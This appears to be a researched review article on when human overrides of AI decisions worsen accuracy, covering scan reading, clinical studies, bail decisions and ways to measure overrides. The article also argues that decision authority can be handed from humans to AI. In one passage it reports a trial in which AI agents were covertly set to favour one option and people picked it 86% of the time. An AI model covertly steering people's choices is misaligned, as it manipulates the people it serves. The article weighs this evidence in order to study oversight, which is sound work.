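# Handing decision authority from humans to AI when human overrides make results worse

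## When a human override helps and when it harms

Many AI systems work under a person who can overrule them. A radiologist can reject a program's reading of a scan, and a driver can steer against a lane-keeping system. An override is a human decision that replaces what the AI recommended or was about to do. Overrides are meant to catch the AI's mistakes, but people also overrule the AI when it is right, and overrides become more likely to do harm as the AI improves or the person tires. Once overrides do more harm than good, an organisation has a reason to consider a handover, which is a transfer of decision authority from the human to the AI. It then also needs a way to transfer that authority back to the human, which is called the return.

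There are good reasons to give people the power to override a model. Humans have access to context that models often lack, according to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with artificial agents. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote of "broken leg" cases, in which a person correctly spots an error in a statistical prediction, typically because the formula leaves out a decisive fact. People may also need to step in when a model loses accuracy as conditions change, or when equipment breaks down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists both among the risks that human oversight should guard against, though it warns that oversight itself fails easily. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) adds that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically. That can justify keeping a human responsible for a decision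 even where the human's judgment adds errors.

### The scan-reading example

A hypothetical hospital reads 10,000 scans a quarter for one yes-or-no finding. The AI alone is right on 92% of them, so it makes 800 errors. Doctors see its answer before they sign, and they override it 800 times that quarter (the match with the number of AI errors is a coincidence). They are right in 340 of those cases and wrong in 460.

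Because the question has only two answers, an override is right exactly when the AI was wrong. The good overrides remove 340 errors and the bad ones add 460:

800 − 340 + 460 = 920 errors

The net value of overrides is the harm they prevent minus the harm they cause, compared with leaving the AI's decisions in place. Here, overrides prevent 340 errors a quarter and cause 460, so accuracy falls from 92% to 90.8%. If every error is equally bad, the overrides do a net harm of 120 extra errors a quarter.

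Only the scans on which the doctors overrode the AI affect the difference in errors between doctors using the AI and the AI alone. When the doctors accept a wrong answer from the AI, it counts as an error for both. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use the same fact in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to estimate how an algorithm would have done on its own in a court where it only gave advice.

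If a missed finding and a false alarm are equally harmful, overrides help when more than half of them are right, and these doctors' overrides are right 42.5% of the time. But the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose the overrides, on balance, removed 180 missed findings and added 300 false alarms, which again makes 120 extra errors. A hospital that considers one miss worse than 1.67 false alarms should then keep the overrides. Ben-Michael and colleagues account for this difference by setting the loss from a miss at one and varying the loss from a false alarm. These comparisons also require someone to eventually learn the right answer for every scan, which is often impossible because the outcome is observed only for the decision actually taken (the selective labels problem).

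### Why the doctors' own accuracy does not settle it

Whether overrides help is a separate question from who reads scans better. Suppose the same doctors, reading without the AI, would be right on 90% of scans, and their first readings differ from the AI's on 1,200. Of these, the doctors are right on 500 and the AI on 700. The table below covers those 1,200 scans. Its names for the four patterns come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how human and AI judgments combine.

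| Doctor's first reading | AI's answer | Final decision | Scans | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | 340 | corrective overriding |
| right | wrong | wrong | 160 | detrimental adherence |
| wrong | right | wrong | 460 | detrimental overriding |
| wrong | right | right | 240 | correct adherence |

When they disagreed with the AI, the doctors kept their own reading in 68% of the cases where it was right and 66% of the cases where it was wrong, so they could barely tell which disagreements they should win. Errors would have fallen to 300 if they had kept all 500 right readings and dropped all 700 wrong ones, and risen to 1,500 if they had done the opposite. In both scenarios, the doctors' accuracy on their own is 90% and the AI's is 92%.

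The 460 scans are cases of under-reliance, which means rejecting a machine's output when it was right. The 160 are errors from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own information should have led one to reject it. The net value of overrides leaves out these 160 because no override took place, even though the hospital employed a doctor to make such corrections.

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. The hospital does not have it, because doctors with the AI reach 90.8%, which beats the doctors alone but not the AI alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and its update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), report the same order on average.

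The 42.5% is invented but plausible. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases, the AI's answer contradicted the person's first judgment and was right, but people adopted it only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI's answer contradicted the person's first judgment and was wrong, and people rejected it 80% of the time. These rounded averages imply that people were right in roughly 43% of their overrides. Many participants were laypeople recruited online, and in some datasets people with AI advice beat the AI alone, so we can't assume the 43% applies to a radiology department.

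### The crossing point

The crossing point is the point from which the net value of overrides, for a given task and group of cases, is negative. A formula that Berger and colleagues give for the accuracy of an advised human makes it possible to work out where it lies. Let *h* be the human's accuracy without advice and *a* the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of right readings that the human keeps against a wrong AI, and *w* the share of wrong readings that the human keeps against a right AI. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy from the formula leaves the net value of overrides per case:

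*h*(1 − *a*)*r* − (1 − *h*)*aw*

The first term is the corrections and the second is the damage. As the AI improves, the first shrinks and the second grows. They are equal when

*a* / (1 − *a*) = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [*r* / *w*]

Human overrides make results worse when the odds that the AI is right exceed the odds that the human is right, multiplied by the share of right readings the human keeps divided by the share of wrong readings they keep. For doctors who are right 90% of the time and keep right and wrong readings equally often, overrides start to do harm once the AI's accuracy passes 90%. If the doctors behaved like the average participant in the ten datasets, who kept 80% of right answers and 66% of wrong ones, the threshold would be 91.6%. If they kept 80% of their right readings and only 20% of their wrong ones, it would be 97.3%. A hospital can therefore raise the threshold considerably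 by teaching doctors when to defer to the AI, even if they get no better at reading scans.

The formula assumes that human and AI errors are independent, but in practice some scans are hard for both. Shared errors bring the crossing point forward for any doctor with some skill at picking when to disagree, because the doctor would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. The formula also assumes that people's habits stay the same as the AI improves. Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies, in which a strong advantage for the algorithm erodes people's corrective interventions, so *r* falls as *a* rises.

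### The right to decide and the power to decide

In the scan example, the doctor's view prevails whenever she insists on it, and the hospital's rules entitle her to insist. The first fact means she has decision authority, which belongs to whoever's judgment settles the case in practice when human and AI disagree. The second, separate fact means she has the formal decision right, which is the legal or institutional entitlement to make the final decision, whether or not anyone uses it.

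The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. A boss who knows too little about the alternatives approves the proposal anyway, for fear of picking something worse. This is more likely when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone does not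 show how often the agents changed the choice, but the result is still a reason to treat a signature as poor evidence of who decided. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the decision.

Unlike the doctors, the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model learns either everything about the options or nothing, so she overrules only when she knows better. The 460 bad overrides could not occur in this model, because they come from people who wrongly think they are informed.

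Decision authority can pass to the AI without anyone choosing it, when tired doctors approve whatever appears on the screen. A hospital can also transfer authority deliberately while leaving doctors the formal right to decide. Where the law requires human oversight, this is often the only way to transfer it.

### Three ways a human becomes a liability

A net value of −120 reveals a harm without revealing its cause, and the kind of handover that would help depends on the cause.

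The AI may have overtaken people on the task as a whole. In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) expect this to happen gradually, because human ability at a task stays roughly flat while the model's rises. People first supervise the model, then work with it as a partner. The model becomes autonomous after a "zone of uncertainty", in which it is unclear how its strengths compare with people's. Letting experts choose when to intervene is risky during this transition, because they may not know when their judgment is better than the model's. Handing over too early makes results worse, while waiting too long allows avoidable errors to continue. Chignell and colleagues would require strong evidence before changing the status quo.

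Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) derive a similar trajectory mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, so they count shared evidence twice. If the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best, regardless of how much their information overlaps with the AI's. If people do learn to use the AI better, that happens later.

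If human overrides make results worse across a whole task, a standing rule is enough to make the AI's answer final for every scan of that kind until someone revises the rule. No one has to decide case by case whether to allow an override, so the hospital can spend months on the evidence. It should, because overrides may still be improving results. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-assessment instrument recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had. Yet the instrument on its own would have done worse than the judge, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no crime if released.

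A standing rule is too broad when the harmful overrides come from particular people or types of case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events. An average over all the judges would hide that minority. Overrides can also help in some types of case and harm in others. Suppose that 150 of the hospital's 800 overrides concern patients with metal implants, and that the doctors are right in 110 of them. Those overrides prevent 70 errors on balance, while the other 650 add 190. Giving every scan to the AI would reduce errors from 920 to 800, but letting doctors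 continue to override it on implant scans alone would reduce them to 730. This calls for case-by-case assignment, or deferral, which sends each case to either the AI or a human, depending on which is expected to do better.

Neither a standing rule nor assignment by type of case helps when a normally good operator is momentarily tired, misinformed or too late. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) describe a distracted driver who does nothing when the car ahead brakes hard, and another who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. Even a driver who fully understands the situation may lack the time to act. A standing rule would take control away from someone who nearly always drives well, and assignment by type of case would require predicting when her attention will lapse. Transferring control within seconds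 could help, and the machine may have to start the transfer, because a driver who has not noticed the danger will not hand over control. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the principle "the human must have final authority over the automation" is correct only in some contexts. The computer can also misjudge, and emergency braking on a clear road can cause a collision from behind.

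## Evidence that human involvement can lower accuracy

Researchers have often compared the accuracy of human-AI teams with that of the AI alone, but they have seldom counted overrides. This comparison shows whether overrides helped on balance, but not how many there were, who made them, or whether many good and bad ones nearly cancelled out. With a chatbot, even the overall effect is uncertain, because its answers depend on what the user types. The advice a doctor received may differ from the answers the chatbot gave when researchers tested it alone.

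### The average across experiments

The broadest evidence is about human-AI teams and does not count overrides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse), but 0.64 better than people alone. These figures are Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples.

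Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The second figure is the most relevant to overrides. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of that loss must come from people rejecting advice they should have followed.

Three experiments in the sample used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible but untested. Part of the pattern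 follows from the formula for the crossing point without it, because a more accurate person has more right answers to keep and fewer wrong ones to insist on, even if she is no better at judging when to insist.

The losses (−0.27) were concentrated in decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, teams did 0.19 better than the better partner. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in most decision tasks the human and the AI each produce a complete answer and the human then picks one, whereas creative work is easier to divide into parts. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to humans and AI in advance.

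The comparison is a little harsh because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, and when the two are nearly equal, which one scores higher is partly luck. The results also varied enormously, and almost 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital.

*AutoAnalysis*, a later update run on 26 October 2026, found a somewhat larger loss. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone, across 1,955 results from 420 papers, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone, across the 171 results that allowed this comparison. Removing eight outlying experiments cuts the loss to 0.20. The exact figure deserves some caution because AI agents searched for the papers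 and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact size matters less than the fact that the loss also appeared with a different technology.

Medical reviews can look much more favourable. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI reported positive outcomes. These comparisons don't show whether clinicians using AI do better than AI alone, so they don't contradict the meta-analyses.

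### Two clinical studies that count overrides

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians at a Korean hospital to diagnose 100 photographs of the inside of the ear. The clinicians first worked alone and then, three months later, with an AI's answer on screen. The main diagnosis was chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The clinicians' unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases. When they saw the AI's answer, they accepted it in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. They were right in 33 of the 104.

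In some of the other 71 cases, the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong, because there were three options. The study's other counts help estimate how often the AI was right. It was wrong on 5 of the 100 images, which gives 65 wrong answers across 13 readers. Clinicians accepted 16 of those answers, and in another 9 to 14 cases they had made the same mistake themselves at the first reading. That leaves 35 to 40 wrong AI answers among the 104 rejections, so the AI was right in 64 to 69 of them, about twice as often as the clinicians.

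Even this understates the damage, because the 104 cases include only those in which the clinician's first reading differed from the AI's. In another 33 overrides, a clinician who had first given the same correct answer as the AI switched to a wrong one while the correct answer was on screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these to readers being inconsistent over time, which is consistent with a median reading time of three seconds. Overall, the clinicians made 129 errors with the AI's help, and the AI alone would have made 65. The 33 overrides account for roughly half of the extra errors.

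At every level of experience, doctors who rejected the AI's answer were wrong more often than right. The three professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections, the senior residents in 14 of 30 and the junior residents in 8 of 48. Yi and colleagues suspect that automation bias also affected the professors, who sometimes changed a correct "neither" to a disease after seeing the AI's answer. Their counts give this little support, because the professors went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 15 times but switched to a wrong AI answer at most twice.

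The other study concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without AI. In 1,034 decisions made with the AI's help, the endoscopists wrongly overrode a correct AI 165 times and rightly overrode a wrong AI 55 times. Only a quarter of their overrides were right, and together the overrides led to 110 fewer correct diagnoses than following the AI would have.

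Roser and colleagues write that blind trust in the AI would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. That figure counts the 165 harmful overrides but not the 55 helpful ones. Blind trust would have prevented both, so the net gain in accuracy would have been 10.6 percentage points.

The table puts the two studies side by side, using figures worked out from their published counts.

| | Ear photographs (Yi and colleagues) | Barrett's videos (Roser and colleagues) |
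|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 64% right | 69% right |
| Clinicians with AI | 90% right | 74% right |
| AI alone | 95% right | 85% right |
| Clinician right, AI wrong: clinician keeps own reading | about 70% | 71% |
| Clinician wrong, AI right: clinician rejects the AI | about 15% | 64% |
| AI accuracy at which overrides start to do harm, by the formula | about 89% | about 71% |

The last row is approximate because the formula assumes that human and AI errors are independent and works best for tasks with two possible answers. Even so, the two groups' overrides lowered accuracy for different reasons. When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they could barely tell when they were right. The ear clinicians could tell quite well, but the AI was right in about 445 of their initial disagreements with it and wrong in only about 55. Rejecting even a small share of those right answers did more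 harm than catching the wrong ones did good. Training in when to defer to the AI could help the endoscopists a great deal, but the ear clinicians would have to be extraordinarily selective for their overrides to improve accuracy.

### Doctors working with language models

The evidence on chatbots is less direct. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model much less capable than those of 2026. One group could consult the AI from the start, while physicians in the other wrote down their own assessments before seeing the AI's. In both groups, the AI could also produce a synthesis that compared the physician's assessment with its own and criticised each.

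Graders scored 254 completed cases on a 19-point scale that covered the reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median.) The 87% average was not significantly different from the physicians' scores with AI, but it comes from only 30 AI responses, too few to establish that physicians with AI did as well as the AI alone.

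This trial compares teams with AI, and its scores don't show how often physicians overrode the AI. In the group where physicians answered first, their assessments influenced the AI's, even though the AI had been instructed to form its own view beforehand. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of sampled cases when the AI had seen the physician's answer and in 3% when it had not. A physician who accepts such a second opinion may just be agreeing with herself, in which case agreement between her and the AI is weak evidence that either is right.

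Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. The average improvement of seven points in the overall score therefore includes cases in which AI advice made a physician worse.

An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring found a much larger gap between team and AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians an unmodified chatbot, which did not significantly improve their performance. The median score was 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 92% for the chatbot alone. The customised system in the later trial may have helped physicians use advice that those in the earlier trial had ignored. But the two groups also differed in experience, as 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never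 used generative AI, against 8% in the later one. If better collaboration explains even part of the improvement, some of the earlier shortfall was avoidable, and an organisation should try to reduce any such shortfall before deciding on a handover.

### What simulated cases leave out

All of these clinical studies used photographs, videos or written cases, which probably makes human overrides look worse than they would in practice. A doctor in practice can take a history, examine the patient or order another test. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts and given the same ones to the doctor and the AI. That removes the best reason for an override, which is that the human has information the AI lacks. The judges in Dane County, who had actual defendants in front of them, did better than the instrument's recommendations.

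The choice of cases also affects the results. Yi and colleagues kept only photographs on which two specialists had agreed, and left healthy ears out of the test. Excluding disputed images probably raised the measured accuracy of both the clinicians and the AI, and the AI also had the advantage of training on images from the same hospital. In the Barrett's study, 51 of the 96 videos showed abnormal or cancerous tissue, a far higher share than endoscopists normally see. If an AI's errors are mostly false alarms, doctors have few chances to correct them in a test set with few healthy patients.

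Other biases run in the opposite direction. Volunteers in a quiet study are not interrupted or tired from a night shift, and some may take less care when no patient can come to harm. The simulations are good evidence that qualified clinicians reject correct advice often enough to lower accuracy, but poor evidence of how often this happens on a ward. Breast screening trials, which involve real patients and measure later cancers as the outcome, provide better evidence of that.

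### Why doctors reject correct advice

One cause is that people give the AI's evidence too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on AUROC, a measure of how well a reader ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Yet AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that they gave the AI's output too little weight. The study compared radiologists with and without AI and did not count overrides, but it suggests why people make bad ones.

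For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a finding that is nine times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one. If this is independent evidence, the odds should rise ninefold to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If the radiologist gives the finding only half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale), she multiplies the odds by three instead and reaches 43%. She then overrides the AI by reporting no disease, even though its finding raised her estimate.

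A doctor is justified in discounting the AI's prediction somewhat, because it may be based on the same shadow she saw, but she rarely knows how much of the AI's evidence she has already used.

Uncertainty can also lead people to reject correct AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Participants read each scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on harder scans with bleeding.

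*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, from knee scans to heart traces. They answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice and lowered accuracy more. Such comparisons depend on the AI's accuracy, though. If an AI is right 90% of the time, people have nine chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice, so rejecting good advice can lower accuracy more in total even if people are more prone to the opposite mistake.

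The endoscopists in the Barrett's study often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that its answer "did not feel right". Some disliked how the AI presented a lesion, because the magnification or the time spent on the lesion differed from what they would have chosen. Experts were consistently more confident than non-experts, regardless of their performance.

Roser and colleagues conclude that experienced endoscopists were especially reluctant to trust the AI. They base this on 11 cases in which someone changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one despite correct advice, and experts accounted for only five of them. Across all decisions, experts and non-experts went wrong against a correct AI at nearly the same rate (16.3% and 15.8%). In a study of 140 radiologists, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues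 (2024) likewise found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefits from AI. Seniority is therefore a poor basis for deciding who may override the AI, and a hospital would do better to look at each doctor's record.

### When wrong advice drags people down

There is equally good evidence that wrong suggestions from AI lead people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

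The experiment was set up to show the danger of accepting every suggestion from an "AI". It measures how often readers failed to override wrong suggestions, and the researchers chose the "AI" error rate themselves. But its figures also allow a rough comparison with the "AI" alone, which was right on 28 of the 40 later mammograms (70%). If the reported rates apply to those 40, inexperienced readers got about 62% right and very experienced readers about 71%. The inexperienced readers would have done better to accept every suggestion. They followed most of the wrong ones, but they also rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

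Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed the randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?* to measure automation bias among physicians who use the language model ChatGPT-4o. They planned to compare physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with physicians who receive error-free ones. This comparison isolates the harm from wrong advice, but it can't show whether overrides help on balance, which depends on how often the AI errs in ordinary use.

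Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a sharp drop in accuracy in a study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. In a remote-monitoring exercise, each participant rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each of ten patients would need emergency care. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, an AI prediction of the patient's risk, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

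Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance deteriorated by more than 100%. These percentages are relative changes in a score based on the worry ratings, not percentage points of accuracy. The annotations did little to protect participants from wrong predictions, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Participants mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

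The study compares people with and without AI and doesn't count overrides. It does show a weakness in the case for keeping a human in charge as a safeguard, because the participants were least able to catch the AI's errors when it failed badly. But Ohio State University reports that neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case. Without supervision, the AI would still have made its worst errors, so a handover would need some other protection against them.

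### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A doctor who disagrees with an AI has only unreliable clues about which of them is right, such as how sure she feels and how clear the image is. The more readily she overrides the AI, the more of its errors she will catch, but the more of its right answers she will reject. Because her clues are imperfect, she will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones however cautious she is. A department with a mix of stubborn and compliant doctors will also make both kinds of error.

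Training that makes doctors more suspicious of AI in general only moves them along this scale. In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists' first readings conflicted with a correct AI 240 times and with a wrong one 70 times. If a warning about automation bias had made them ten percentage points more likely to keep their own reading in each disagreement, they would have kept 7 more correct diagnoses and 24 more wrong ones. An equal shift toward trusting the AI would have corrected 24 more wrong diagnoses and lost 7 correct ones. If the AI had been wrong in most disagreements, the warning would have been the better policy.

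Both errors can fall only if doctors get better at telling good advice from bad. In the Barrett's study, the AI's marking on the video had been stable in 82% of cases where endoscopists switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 38% of cases where they switched from right to wrong. A flickering marking may therefore be a reason to look again. The radiologists in Rajpurkar's study did best with AI advice when they were unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made their performance worse.

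General explanations have had mixed results. On average, they made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but in *AutoAnalysis* people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Annotations helped with the head scans but did almost nothing for the nursing students.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tests a nudge against automation bias in 72 physicians trained in AI. The stated goal, rightly, is for physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. Whether such a nudge works depends as much on how often physicians follow correct advice as on how often they catch wrong answers.

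## Measuring whether overrides help

The studies of ear photographs and Barrett's videos could count good and bad overrides because the researchers already knew the right answer for every image. Hospitals often don't know the right answer for a patient. Suppose an AI recommends admitting a patient with internal bleeding and the doctor sends him home instead. The hospital can find out how he fared at home, but not how he would have fared if admitted. If he bleeds again, the override looks like a mistake, although he might have bled again on the ward too. When a doctor admits a patient whom the AI would have sent home, the hospital never learns whether he needed to be admitted.

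This is the selective labels problem. It also affects banks, which see repayment only from people they lent to, and courts, which see misconduct only from people they released. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. An AI's training data can have the same gap. If doctors send home only patients who look well, the records of discharged patients leave out everyone who looked ill. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates the risk among people a human has already selected, not among everyone.

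The decision may also change the outcome, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats separately from selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues divide defendants into three groups, and the same division works for patients. Some would come to harm only at home, some would come to harm anywhere, and some would be fine anywhere. Admission helps only the first group. A patient who deteriorates at home might have come to harm on the ward too, so even a known outcome doesn't fully settle whether the doctor was wrong.

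The bail trial in Dane County shows how much outcome data can be missing. When the judge had seen the instrument's recommendation, the judge overrode it in 232 of 948 cases. In 162 of these, the judge released someone without a deposit against a recommendation of cash bail, so the court could observe the outcome. In the other 70, the judge required cash bail against a recommendation of release without a deposit, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released that way. These 70 overrides could have done anything from preventing 70 errors, if all of those people would have offended, to causing 70, if none would have. That range of 140 errors is about 15% of all cases, before any statistical uncertainty.

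An analyst can estimate the missing quantities, as Liu and colleagues show, by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. This means that patients with identical records face the same risk whether or not the doctor sent them home. But the best argument for overrides is that doctors notice things the record lacks, and the assumption rules that out, so it's better to collect data that make the assumption unnecessary.

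### Recording both judgments first

The simplest remedy is to have the doctor and the AI each record a judgment before seeing the other's. The hospital later checks both against a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up. This suits scan reading because the decision can't change whether the disease was present on the day of the scan.

The judgments have to be independent because advice changes decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Human judgments can also influence an AI's, as when GPT-4 repeated the diagnoses of physicians who had answered first.

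The hospital also needs to record the doctor's final decision after she has seen the AI's answer. In the ear study, clinicians who had at first agreed with the AI went on to make 33 harmful overrides, which a comparison of first readings would have missed.

This method fails when the decision determines who gets the reference test. If the AI reports disease and the doctor overrules it, the patient probably won't have a biopsy, so the hospital will discover a mistake only if symptoms appear later. The hospital would need to follow up a random sample of overrides, both those that rejected the AI's finding of disease and those that found disease where the AI had not, but it could skip the scans on which the doctor accepted the AI's answer. For decisions about treatment or admission, however, no later test can show what would have happened under the rejected option.

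When outcomes are missing, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but it would conceal any mistake they all make.

### Withholding the override at random

An organisation can test whether overrides help, without knowing the right answer for each case, by making the AI's decision final in a random selection of cases and letting people override it in the rest. The two groups are alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes shows the effect of allowing overrides. This works even when the decision changes the outcome.

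Businesses can measure whether overrides help fairly easily. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected a car-parts retailer's profits. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure the commercial effect of managers' overrides at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms set most prices.

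Suppose the scan-reading hospital made the AI's answer final on a random half of its 10,000 scans. It should expect an error rate of 8% in that half and 9.2% in the other. The difference of 1.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.56 points, so it would barely be distinguishable from chance. The doctor and the AI agree on most scans, and the experiment changes nothing on those.

In a better design, doctors can enter every override, and the hospital randomly chooses which ones take effect. Of the 800 overrides, about 400 would take effect and about 400 would not, with error rates of 57.5% and 42.5% respectively. The difference is now 15 points, with a standard error of 3.5. The result is twice as clear, though the hospital blocks no more overrides than before.

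Doctors may take less care over an override that might not count, which would make their judgment look worse than it is. The greater obstacle is ethical, because a hospital would have to leave the AI's answer in place when a doctor believes it will hurt the patient. While a retailer can accept a wrong price for brake pads from an algorithm, a hospital may be legally barred from taking that risk with a patient.

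Where a human must decide, researchers can randomise whether the human sees the AI's advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with judges. Because assignment is random, the same share of defendants in each group would behave well if released. So if judges with advice correctly release ten more of these defendants, they must also needlessly impose cash bail on ten fewer. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much the advice changes the error rate, despite some of the missing data. For the AI alone, they can calculate only a range, because no case in the trial left the decision to the AI.

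### Comparing judges who see similar cases

Courts sometimes assign cases to judges largely by rota, which creates something close to an experiment. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They released 83% of defendants, so misconduct outcomes are missing for the other 17%.

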